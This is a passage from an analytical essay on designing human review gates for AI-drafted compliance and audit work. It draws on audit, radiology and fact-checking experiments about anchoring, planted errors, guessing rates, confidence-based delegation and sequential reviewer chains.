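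The researchers predict that auditors who hand a task to AI will feel less motivated by their work and show poorer judgment on the next task. In the first experiment, junior auditors will examine a bank's estimated loan losses. Some will do the work themselves, while others will watch an AI do most of it and record the outcome. Both groups will spend the same total time and handle about the same number of loans, so neither should be more tired or more practised. They will then answer questions about their motivation.

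In the second experiment, more senior auditors will do the same task and then judge a different client's loan losses. The second case contains planted errors. Some can be found in a single piece of information, such as a description of market conditions, while others can be found only by combining several pieces, such as the returns on one type of property and developments in one region. Software will record how long each auditor spends on each piece of information. Before the second case, some of the auditors will rank the things that make work rewarding, to test whether doing so restores their motivation.

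Each experiment is meant to have about 120 participants. The second splits its participants into four groups of about 30, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

Research outside auditing somewhat supports the prediction about motivation. According to American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a study of more than 3,500 people found that using AI improved their performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they moved on to tasks without it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that people who think AI did the creative part of a task find the task less meaningful and put in less effort.

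But boredom does not always lead to missed errors. Peters also tested whether auditors who had used an automated tool were less vigilant on later tasks, and found no evidence that they were. If Holmstrom and Peters find an effect, organisations would have to consider what reviewers were doing earlier in the day, because a compliance officer who spent the morning approving AI-written emails might read technical documentation less carefully in the afternoon.

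### Motives, and answers to questions

Apart from reviewers' attitudes, an AI's draft differs from a person's in ways that make it easier or harder to check.

A client has a motive to distort its draft in its own favor, which makes the draft less trustworthy but helps the auditor decide where to look. For example, if a bank used only two of three price indices, the auditor can guess that the third was less favorable to the bank. An AI has no stake in the accounts, so its drafts should contain less deliberate distortion. But if it leaves out an index by accident, the auditor can't use its interests to predict which one is missing or whether the error helps or hurts the client. The errors that remain in an AI's draft should therefore be harder to find.

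The people behind an AI's draft may still have a motive. The AI in the compliance example reads sales material written by people who want to sell the tool. The PCAOB speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* cites press reports that companies use generative AI to help write their financial reports and to gather information for journal entries. The client and the AI are then effectively the same drafter, and managers can ask for new versions until they get one they like. An auditor who is less skeptical of the text because an AI wrote it would overlook the managers who chose it.

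Auditors can also question people. They can ask a manager why the bank dropped the third index, then ask the analyst who ran the numbers the same question. If the answers differ, the auditor has something to investigate. A manager who lies to an auditor risks serious consequences.

A reviewer can question an AI too, and will get an answer within seconds. This should make review easier when the reviewer asks where something is, such as "Which documents mention a score or a ranking?", because the reviewer can open those documents. It helps less when the reviewer asks why the AI reached its conclusion, because the answer is new text that may not describe what produced the draft. The answer may still sound convincing, so a reviewer who doesn't check it against the file could become more confident in a wrong classification.

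### Fluent text and guesses

A junior colleague who is unsure often shows it, with a question mark in the margin or a gap in the workpapers, so the reviewer knows where to start. *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, argues that generative AI gives no such signal, even when it is wrong.

In 2025, the accountancy body ICAEW tried several general-purpose AI tools on audit work. According to its *Testing Gen AI platforms*, one tool rated a company low risk, partly because the company had used the same auditor for a long time. The tool missed that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might point to weak controls. Another tool rated the company moderate risk. Much stronger models have since replaced these tools, but a polished report still doesn't show that the model took such warning signs into account.

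Fluent writing makes review harder, but the size of the problem depends on the model, because some models admit that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a wide range of subjects. It then calculates a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

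The guessing rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports the lowest rates for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%. A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers in the same ranking, at 68%, but its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46. That means it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, for a guessing rate of about 69%.

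Suppose one model, like Fable 5.1, answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 69% of the rest, while another answers 45 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest. For simplicity, assume neither gives partial answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Left blank | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, guesses often | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |
| Knows less, rarely guesses | 45 | 2 | 53 | 4% |

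The first model's draft looks more complete, but almost a quarter of its answers are wrong and look just like the correct ones. The second model's draft leaves the reviewer with more work, but the reviewer can see from the blanks where it is needed. An organisation that chose between the models only by the number of correct answers would pick the first, whose draft is harder to review.

These rates don't predict how often a compliance summary will be wrong, because the test measures what models can recall, whereas the AI in the example can read the file. The test also can't measure how often a model leaves out a fact that nobody asked about. A company would have to measure both kinds of error on its own files.

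The rates can also change a lot from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, the rate at maximum effort was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A senior auditor can learn over several years that a colleague is careless about leases, but an officer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again when the company switches models, even to a better one.

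### One mistake in thousands of files

An AI that drafts every classification in a company can repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas a colleague can repeat it only in the files they work on.

Suppose the AI drafts 10,000 classifications and gets 200 wrong because it always treats the phrase "match value" as a formatting detail. A reviewer who catches this mistake once can get all 200 files corrected, if they report it and someone searches the other files for the phrase. A hundred human drafters might also get 200 files wrong between them, but for many different reasons, so catching one mistake would correct only one file.

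Repetition could therefore make review much easier. If each wrong draft has only a 1% chance of being caught, independently of the others, the chance that reviewers catch at least one of the 200 is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The calculation fails if the reviewers share a blind spot. If none of them knows that a match value is a score, they may approve all 200 drafts. An officer who catches the error but corrects only that draft, without telling anyone, leaves the other 199 unchanged.

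Repetition can also make a mistake look like company policy. A reviewer who reads an odd interpretation in one colleague's draft may well ask about it. But an officer who has seen the same sentence about match values in thirty approved files might reasonably assume it is policy, even though the AI wrote all thirty and nobody decided the question.

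## Which gate designs preserve independent checking?

An AI's draft cannot influence reviewers who reach their verdict before they see it. But deciding first uses up most of the time the AI saved, and the check is still only as good as the reviewers' own judgment. Designs that take less time also give less protection against the draft's influence.

### Judging before seeing the draft

In the simplest version, the compliance officer reads the file, records "high-risk" or "not high-risk", and cites the page that decided it before seeing the AI's draft. Software can enforce this order by locking the draft until the officer has answered. If the two verdicts differ, the officer goes back to the evidence and records what determined the final verdict.

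Locking in the officer's verdict before showing the draft counters anchoring, because the officer has no conclusion to start from. It also leaves a record of the officer's first verdict, the draft's verdict and the final one, so the company can see how often officers give way to the draft, which it can't see with an ordinary gate. An officer in a hurry can still defeat the lock by entering "not high-risk" after five seconds, since most products are not high-risk, but asking for a page reference makes that harder.

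Radiologists can read a scan alone first and then again with the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment on how jurors might see this practice. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain although an AI had flagged the scan. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's flag in view, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it.

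The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the experiment measures blame, not accuracy. It suggests reviewers have a personal reason to prefer this order. That is a little worrying, because the radiologist who was blamed less had looked twice and still dismissed a correct warning.

People who have formed their own view often do dismiss good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compare online fact-checkers in their own experiment with professional radiologists in an earlier one, who judged cases both with and without AI. They describe each group with two weights:

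log-odds of the final judgment = b × log-odds of the AI's estimate + c × log-odds of the person's own estimate

Combining two independent opinions correctly means giving each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87. The fact-checkers gave the AI's opinion 0.8 and their own 1.6.

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that something is wrong and the AI says 80%. If the prior odds are even, the correct combined estimate is about 63%. The radiologists' weights give 41% and the fact-checkers' give 44%, so both groups would stay below 50% when they should be above it. The radiologists would do so because they discount the AI, and the fact-checkers because they overrate themselves.

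Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's draft might make reviewers even less willing to change their minds, since people may defend what they have put in writing. So this order is most useful for reviewers who would otherwise form no view of their own, such as the officer who reads only the summary.

The reviewer and the AI can also rate each case separately, with someone settling only the cases where they disagree. *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews* compared human and AI ratings of the risk of bias in medical studies, using models that are now old. The overall ratings agreed 61% of the time, and the study concluded that the AI still needed to be paired with an independent human reviewer. At that rate, someone would have to settle 39 of every 100 cases. Nobody would recheck the other 61, so any mistake that the human and the AI shared would go uncorrected.

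An officer who judges first does the whole classification, which took 120 minutes in the earlier example. The AI saves only the time needed to write it up.

### Hiding the rating and showing the evidence

A company can recover some of that time if the AI finds the relevant passages without showing the officer its conclusion. The officer sees the pages on what the recruitment tool does with a CV, but not the AI's conclusion that the tool is "not high-risk".

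Hiding an AI's rating makes reviewers' judgments less accurate when the AI is better at the task than they are. Agarwal and colleagues asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true. In the second stage, 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements.

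People who saw the AI's probability were right 72.3% of the time. Those who did not see it were right 68.9% of the time, even though they spent about 8% longer on each statement.

Giving reviewers less information from the AI might improve accuracy in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people cut their effort by nearly 40% when they received more precise AI assessments, and were more accurate overall with a less precise AI. In the earlier radiology experiment, hiding the AI's assessment also improved accuracy in some cases. Whether to limit the information therefore depends on how much reviewers would reduce their effort if they had it, and how much they could find out alone. The compliance officer who currently opens nothing could do much more.

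The fact-checkers who worked without the AI's probability got no other help from it. The experiment didn't test showing them evidence while hiding the conclusion, and that design would probably cause a smaller loss than the 3.4 points measured.

Even when the rating is hidden, the AI still influences the officer by choosing the passages. True but one-sided estimates made auditors more willing to accept a client's figure, and ten passages about format conversion could sway the officer in the same way. A safer version also requires the officer to read certain pages regardless of what the AI selects, such as the section of the technical documentation that lists the tool's outputs.

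### Linking each sentence to its source

If the draft stays visible, linking each sentence to its source page makes checking easier. The links don't reduce anchoring, because the officer still reads the conclusion first.

Lijo's model of a reviewer who decides when to stop shows how much links could help. Suppose they halve the average time it takes to find a defect in the worked example, from 5 minutes to 2.5. The stopping threshold falls from about 0.85% to:

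2.5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.42%

When 5% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer now checks for about 6 minutes instead of 9 and lets through half as many defects. In the default-judgment experiment, law students received quotes from the court file with each of the AI's answers, and they also checked faster and made fewer errors.

The model assumes that the reviewer can find every defect by searching, but links help expose false statements more than omissions. The sentence "the tool converts CVs into a uniform format" can link to a page that fully supports it and still leave out that the tool also scores people. A negative statement is also hard to link, because no page of the file proves that the tool does not score anyone.

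For a negative statement such as "the tool does not score applicants", the company could require the AI to list, as the reference, the documents it searched, its search terms and the passage that comes closest to contradicting the statement. In version B of the file, a search for "score", "rank" and "match" would bring up the page on match values. Seeing the documents and search terms would also let the officer notice if a search was too narrow, which is impossible from the results alone.

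### Prompting a different way of thinking

An officer may open the right page but read it only to confirm the draft. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, explain such behaviour with two mindsets. People in a deliberative mindset are still choosing what to do. They consider both sides, take longer and notice information that is not obviously relevant to the task. People in an implemental mindset have chosen and want to finish. They concentrate on what is plainly relevant and interpret it in favour of their choice. An approval form with boxes to tick encourages the implemental mindset.

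Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, found that putting auditors in a deliberative mindset made them better at identifying unreasonable estimates. These auditors found and used more of the contradictory information scattered through the audit, and they thought more critically about the evidence. Further analysis suggested that they thought differently rather than just working harder. According to Emory Business, the intervention was a simple prompt that worked without the auditors being aware of it.

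The compliance officer needs this kind of help because version B's documents contradict each other. The summary describes a format converter, while the technical documentation describes a match value. A prompt takes almost no effort to add, but officers who see the same one every day may stop noticing it.

Making reviewers argumentative is not the same as getting them to check independently. Auditors who had just argued against scheduling proposals gave stricter ratings, which Brown attributes to a carryover effect. A way of thinking that someone has just used comes to mind more readily in the next task, even an unrelated one.

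The initial test of independence can separate counter-arguing from deliberation. An officer in a counter-arguing mood would be harsher on both version A of the file, where the tool does not score applicants, and version B, where it does. A deliberating officer should become more critical only when the file contains something to criticize. A company that tries such prompts should therefore include correct drafts in its trial and check that officers do not reject more of those too.

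Wording can also work through emotion. *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* found that skeptical language in the task improved the quality of auditors' thinking and their judgments of whether an estimate was reasonable. The language also kept them concerned, which was the main reason they recommended more testing. But Nolder and Kadous warn that auditors who sense high risk without knowing why may be unable to design a useful follow-up. An anxious officer might likewise ask for "more documentation" without having found the scoring feature.

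Noticing a problem and acting on it may call for opposite mindsets. *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks in an audit environment* found that a deliberative mindset helps with skeptical judgment and an implemental one with skeptical action. An officer who is good at seeing both sides may still be weighing them when the launch date passes. A fixed rule can trigger the action instead. For example, the software could block approval until any contradiction between two documents is explained.

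### Giving reasons for approval too

A gate that requires an explanation only for rejections nudges unsure reviewers towards approval. Requiring one for approvals too removes this imbalance and adds perhaps a few minutes per draft.

What the form asks for matters more than how much the officer writes. Rixom and Plumlee (2023), in *Eliciting deliberative and implemental mindsets in audit planning*, describe a concern that auditors, who know that partners and regulators will read their work, choose a defensible position and document it instead of thinking the case through. A box labelled "reasons for approval" could have the same effect, with the officer copying the best sentence from the AI's summary.

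Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019), in *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions*, offer a better model. They found that auditors who documented evidence with a balanced focus were less dismissive of evidence that contradicted management. These auditors interpreted the contradicting evidence differently, rather than just writing longer notes about it, and they then evaluated a biased estimate better and took better action.

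The form could ask the compliance officer to name the strongest fact in the file against the proposed classification and explain why it does not change the classification. The officer could answer "None" only if they also listed the documents they had opened. The officer must also write the answer without the AI, because if the same system drafts the classification and the objections to it, a fact missing from one will probably be missing from the other.

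### Planting errors all year round

A company can keep planting errors after it has measured reviewers' catch rate, tell reviewers that it does so, and reveal each error as soon as the reviewer has decided. Airport security uses a version of this, in which software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Planting errors makes wrong drafts more common, which should help if reviewers miss problems partly because they are rare, as the mammogram readers seemed to. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the company plants an error in another 4%, one in 20 of the drafts the officer reviews will be wrong instead of one in 100.

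It also gives the officer a reason to check, but a weaker one than managers might expect. Take the earlier assumptions that 0.5% of drafts are wrong and that an approved error costs the officer 6,000 minutes. Assume too that a targeted check takes 20 minutes and finds 60% of errors. It saves the officer 18 minutes on average, so it is not quite worthwhile. Now assume that one draft in 20 contains a planted error, and that each miss means a 90-minute training session. That adds:

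0.05 × 0.6 × 90 = 2.7 minutes

The total of 20.7 minutes is just enough to make the check worth the officer's time. But if the officer must read the file for two hours to find 80% of errors, checking saves only about 28 minutes even with the planted errors, so the officer will still skip it. Planting errors therefore works best together with changes that make checking quicker.

Feedback alone may teach reviewers less than one would hope. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the correct answer after every statement, but with practice they got faster and hardly more accurate. They also remained overconfident. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Telling an officer "you missed this one" is probably less useful than showing them where the evidence was in the file.

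Someone has to write the planted errors, keep a list of them and make sure none reaches the company's records. Officers will also learn what the errors look like. If the company plants only wrong dates, officers will get better at finding wrong dates, but not necessarily other errors.

### Judging the review, not its outcome

A manager who judges officers by how their approvals turn out is mostly measuring luck. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong and each officer approves 50 a year. A careless officer who catches 10% of errors has a 64% chance of approving no wrong drafts that year, while a careful officer who catches 80% has a 90% chance. Most careless officers would therefore have a clean record, even if the company eventually discovered every error. Judging by outcomes also makes a careful officer look slow for spending two hours confirming that a draft is correct.

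Judging the process avoids this. Nolder and Kadous list measures that researchers use to tell how skeptically auditors work, several of which a document log could supply:

- the share of the available documents that the reviewer examined
- whether the search went beyond the obviously relevant parts
- how soon the reviewer reached the most informative evidence
- whether the reviewer went looking for things or read the documents in the order they came

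An officer who learns that the company counts opened documents can open them all without reading them. Alongside the log, the company therefore needs a measure that is harder to fake, such as the share of planted errors the officer catches. The mock jurors also show that a visible procedure can make a reviewer look better without improving the decision, so a company should establish that a procedure catches errors before rewarding its use.

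### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

All of these designs take time, and a company with thousands of drafts can't use them on every one. It could concentrate its reviewers where they make a difference and accept the AI's answer elsewhere. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests they already engage more with some decisions than with others.

Agarwal and colleagues provide the strongest case for this. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The AI should decide alone whenever:

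max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

The researchers estimated V from 1,501 people in the first stage of the experiment. The AI did better alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people did better in between. For instance, when the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. The second stage tested arrangements based on that estimate.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
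|---|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People who see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its help | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last arrangement was the most accurate and took less than half as much human time as a gate on every statement. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases, where it carries little information, raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

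These figures count against requiring a person to approve everything. The reviewers in the second row were less accurate than the AI they supervised. They overruled it too often, so they were not rubber-stamping. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that removing the reviewers' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their undue distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

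Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would be if the best possible formula, rather than a person, combined people's opinions with the AI's probability in every case. The result was 75.3%, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the cases between people and the AI. People's opinions were rarely good enough to change the answer when the AI was confident, and when it was unsure, people were already deciding about as well as the formula could.

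That calculation used opinions that people gave after seeing the AI's probability, when they had already put in less effort, so it doesn't quite settle the value of an independent first opinion. For statements that the AI was confident were false, the lower effort reduced the chance that people's own information pointed to the right answer by an estimated 2.7 percentage points. But the reduction across all statements was close to zero, so blind opinions would probably not have changed the result much.

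The January 2026 version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues already contained these findings. The August version adds a prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The AI alone is right about 86.4% of the time. People who see its probabilities would be right 83.0% of the time, so a gate on every statement would lower accuracy. The best division of statements between the AI and people would send 13.9% to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%.

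Nobody has tested that prediction on people. It assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as the 2024 participants responded to the same probability from GPT-4o. The statements that remain difficult for a better model may also be harder for people. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

How to divide decisions between the AI and human reviewers also depends on who the reviewers are. Letting the AI decide at 69% confidence makes sense here because the alternative was a member of the public with a search engine and less than a minute. If the reviewer were an expert with the file open, the AI would need to be much more confident to justify letting it decide.

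Unequal costs change the answer even more. The experiment counted a false statement called true as exactly as bad as a true one called false. For the software company, calling a high-risk tool "not high-risk" is far worse than the reverse. Assume, as before, that this mistake costs the company 1,000 hours, and that a two-hour check catches 80% of such mistakes. If x is now the probability that the tool is high-risk, a check is worthwhile when:

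x × 0.8 × 1,000 > 2

The company should skip the check only if x is at most 0.25%, meaning the AI is at least 99.75% sure that the tool is not high-risk. To test whether the AI's stated 99.75% is accurate, the company would need thousands of files with known answers, which few companies have.

An AI can also be wrong for reasons that don't lower its confidence. For example, an AI that treats "match value" as a formatting detail may be as confident about version B as about version A. A gate that sends the officer only uncertain cases would then send neither version.

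### The reply from accountability

There are reasons besides accuracy to have a person approve decisions. A rejected job applicant may want someone to answer for the decision, and a regulator needs to know whom to ask. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may prefer people to make the final decisions, in fact-checking and elsewhere. In their experiment, following that preference lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and many people would accept that loss when the decision concerns someone's job or liberty.

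But a signature only makes someone meaningfully accountable if they could have decided differently. An officer who has one minute for each of 200 drafts a day can take the blame for a mistake without having had a real chance to prevent it. Accountability is therefore a reason to give reviewers time and evidence, and companies usually have less of both to give when they require approval for every draft.

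The company could also make one person accountable for the rule that decides which classifications skip individual review. That person would set the rule, examine a random sample of the skipped classifications, and have the authority to stop the AI if the sample looks bad. They would know more about the AI's mistakes than an officer who approves one summary after another. The weakness is that if a skipped case goes wrong, they can explain the rule but never looked at that product.

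That seems acceptable for an internal label on a spam filter, but much less so for a recruitment tool, where a wrong label removes protections from applicants who have no say in the matter. Where the law requires a person to verify each result, as the AI Act generally will for remote biometric identification, the company can't replace the gate with checks on a sample.

### Rebuilding the compliance officer's gate

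Griffith, Kadous and Young (2021), in *Improving Complex Audit Judgments*, argue that a remedy should address the specific condition that causes the bad judgment. A warning about automation bias would not change the conditions at the company's current gate, where the officer sees the conclusion first, does not need to open the file, and answers no question that would reveal the scoring.

At the new gate, the company first sorts products by what they are for and who buys them. Any product with a use in one of the AI Act's listed areas, such as recruitment, goes to the officer. The company doesn't sort by the AI's draft or its confidence, because an AI that missed the scoring could also fail to flag the product for review.

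The officer then receives the file with the AI's chosen passages marked, but without the draft or the rating. On a form, the officer records what the tool produces about each applicant, whether any output compares or ranks people, which exemption applies, and what in the file counts most strongly against that exemption. To record what the tool produces, the officer has to read the full list of outputs in the technical documentation, regardless of which passages the AI marked. In version B, the match value appears in that list. Like the auditors who had to write down how likely and how large an error could be, the officer has to think about the question before seeing someone else's answer.

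The officer records a classification before seeing the draft. To change it afterward, the officer must cite a page. In 20 cases a year, the company replaces a correct draft with a wrong one to see whether the officer defers to it, then reveals the swap. These tests take little extra time because the officer has already read the file.

Products outside the listed areas keep the AI's classification without individual approval. An officer classifies a random sample of them from the file.

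Every figure in the next table is an assumption, chosen to be consistent with the earlier examples.

| What the calculation assumes | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Products classified per year | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 50 |
| Products in listed areas | 200, with 35 of the wrong drafts |
| Current gate | 5 minutes per product, catches 10% of wrong drafts |
| New gate, classifying from the marked file | 90 minutes per product |
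| New gate, comparing with the draft | 10 minutes per product |
| Wrong drafts caught by the new gate | 80% |
| Random sample of other products | 40 files at 120 minutes each, catches 80% of wrong drafts |
| Preparing the swapped drafts | 20 per year at 30 minutes each |
| Reading every file in full | 120 minutes per product, catches 80% of wrong drafts |

The results follow from those assumptions:

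| Design | Average minutes per product | Hours per year | Errors let through in listed areas | Errors let through elsewhere | Total errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 | 0 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Current gate | 5 | 83 | 31.5 | 13.5 | 45 |
| New gate | 25 | 423 | 7 | 14.4 | 21.4 |
| Full reading of every file | 120 | 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The new gate takes five times as long as the current one and lets through fewer than half as many errors. In the listed areas, where a mistake does the most harm, the number of missed errors falls from about 32 to 7. Elsewhere it rises by about one, because nobody looks at most of those drafts any more.

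Reading the other files in full would save more time than it takes only if an average error among them lost the company more than about 133 hours. That may be true of some product groups, and if so, they should be added to the areas listed for full reading at the gate.

The result depends most on how officers respond to seeing the draft. If they abandon a quarter of their correct first verdicts when the draft is wrong, the catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and seven more errors get through. The swapped drafts are meant to detect this, but 20 are too few for a precise estimate. If the officer abandons a correct verdict in five of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

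The sample of 40 is even weaker. Under these assumptions, it has a better than even chance of turning up no errors, and finding none is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. The company would have to combine several years of results, or sample more, before it could call the unreviewed products safe. If it changed the AI model during that time, it would have to start the count again.

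## Can a second reviewer, human or AI, catch what the first one missed?

Suppose 50 drafts are wrong and the first reviewer misses 70% of them, so 35 get through. If a second reviewer works independently and also misses 70%, about 25 remain. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's signature, relaxes, and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, the second review removes just three or four, leaving about 32.

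In general:

errors left = N × m × s

By planting errors in drafts, a company can estimate what share of wrong drafts the first reviewer misses. To learn what share of those the second reviewer also misses, it has to send the same planted errors through both reviewers.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors without any deference. Suppose half of the 50 errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 60% of those. Neither can recognise the other half, because neither knows that a "match value" is a score. Each reviewer alone catches 30% of all errors. Together they miss 29, including the 25 that neither can recognise. A third reviewer with the same training would reduce that to about 27, but adding more such reviewers would never reduce it below 25.

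Knowing that someone else will look can also make each reviewer less careful. If each catches only 16% of the errors instead of 30%, the two together miss about 35, as many as one reviewer who knew that nobody else would check.

### What each rank of auditor finds

Audit firms have used chains of reviewers for decades. After a senior reviews a junior's workpapers, a manager and a partner review them again. Managers spend more than half their time on these reviews, according to Bamber and Ramsay in *Workpaper Reviews*.

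Researchers divide the errors in workpapers into mechanical ones, such as a column that doesn't add up, and conceptual ones, such as a test that can't show what it was meant to show. In *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, Harding and Trotman (1999) gave auditors hypothetical workpapers. Seniors were better at identifying the conceptual errors, but staff auditors, who rank below them, were better at the mechanical ones. When they combined the results of individual auditors into pairs, a senior with a staff auditor did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. Ramsay (1994) had found a similar difference between managers and seniors.

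A good second reviewer may be someone who looks for different things than the first, even if they are more junior. The compliance officer's classification might benefit more from an assistant who checks every quotation against its source page than from a second lawyer who reads the file the same way the first did.

Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested whether review improves when each rank looks only for the errors it is good at finding. Half of the 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed the workpapers for everything, and the other half looked only for the kind of error assigned to their rank. Seniors and managers combined again did better than either rank alone, but the reviewers with a narrow assignment were significantly less accurate. Differences in what the ranks know are useful, but restricting each rank to its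 own kind of error seems to make review worse, perhaps because a reviewer often notices a conceptual problem while chasing a small discrepancy.

Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, came closest to measuring what reviewers miss by working in sequence. They compared real teams, in which a senior and then a manager reviewed the file, with "nominal" teams, for which the researchers added up what a senior and a manager had each found alone. If working in sequence did no harm, the real teams should have found at least as much.

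When auditors worked in the industry they specialised in, real teams found as many conceptual errors as nominal teams but fewer mechanical ones. Outside their industry, auditors were not effective at finding errors, and real teams found fewer of both kinds than nominal teams. The experiment gives reason to doubt the value of a second signature, because people working in sequence miss some errors they would find alone, and a reviewer who doesn't know the field adds little whether working alone or in sequence.

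### Trusting whoever looked first

One plausible reason for the loss is that later reviewers expect too much of earlier ones. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners which planted errors their managers and seniors would find, and compared the predictions with what managers and seniors had found. The partners were significantly overconfident. Their predictions were worse for seniors than for managers, and worse for conceptual errors than for mechanical ones. They were no better at predicting who would catch important errors than unimportant ones.

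A partner who overestimates the previous reviewer will check too little, like the reviewer in Lijo's model who overestimates the drafter. Reviewers may also overestimate their own work, since *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found them overconfident in their judgments about errors.

A good reputation can change how a reviewer judges the work. Tan and Jamal (2001) studied real teams from audit firms in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?* Each manager rated memos by two of their own seniors, one the firm considered outstanding and one it considered average. When the names were showing, average managers rated the outstanding senior's memo higher. When they rated the memos again later without names, the difference disappeared. Outstanding managers showed no such bias. A company can easily remove the first officer's name from a file, but in a department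 of three people the reviewer will still guess whose it is.

People also adapt their work to whoever will check it. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that reviewers tailor their work to the preferences of the person above them. The reviewers were less aware that the people below them did the same. If the first officer learns that the second always checks the citations, the first will get the citations right, and the remaining errors will mostly be of kinds the second doesn't look for.

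### How the preparer's memo affects the reviewer

Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, in *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability*, tracked a biased judgment from preparer to reviewer. They paired 54 auditors who prepared an assessment, mostly seniors, with 54 who reviewed it, mostly managers. The case came from a real company that had suffered a fraud, and it contained 126 pieces of evidence about the company's controls. Four of the features that participants rated were serious weaknesses.

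Preparers who had to document each component of the controls rated the weaknesses too favourably, giving them 5.6 on a scale where 1 means "highly likely to be a problem", while the others gave them about 3.9. Their memos averaged 52 pieces of evidence, compared with 21 to 28 in the other two formats, and 63% of it was favourable, which probably made the few bad signs look less important.

The reviewers received the memo, the preparer's ratings and all the original evidence. Among those who read the long memos, the half with less experience reviewing such assessments rated the weaknesses at 5.0, close to the preparers' ratings. The more experienced half rated them at 3.8, about the same as reviewers of the other memos. Each half probably had only about nine people, and they reported their own experience, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern fits the idea that a reviewer needs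 to know the subject to resist a long and mostly accurate document. An AI can easily write such a document about the recruitment tool, with forty true sentences about format conversion and one about match values.

### Reviewing at a distance

Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004), in *Electronic versus face-to-face review*, told some auditors to expect a reviewer to meet them in person, some to expect a reviewer to read their file electronically from elsewhere, and others to expect no review. Those who expected to meet the reviewer worked more slowly, made better judgments and relied less on the previous year's workpapers. Those who expected an electronic review generally did no better than those who expected no review.

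Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007) studied the reviewers in a follow-up, *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*. When the review was electronic, the documentation was generally worse, and reviewers neither noticed this nor made up for it, so their own judgments were worse too. Working on a screen may itself be part of the problem. In *The effect of electronic audit environments on performance*, 48 auditors from one Big Four firm were less able to find planted errors in an electronic environment than on paper.

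The gap may have narrowed since the first two experiments, because auditors have had many years to get used to electronic files. But the explanation of the first result, that people prepare better when they expect to answer questions in person, doesn't depend on the software. Expecting a meeting won't make an AI drafter work harder, but it might have that effect on the first human reviewer. A second officer could therefore ask the first to explain in person a few approvals chosen at random after the first has signed.

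### A partner outside the team

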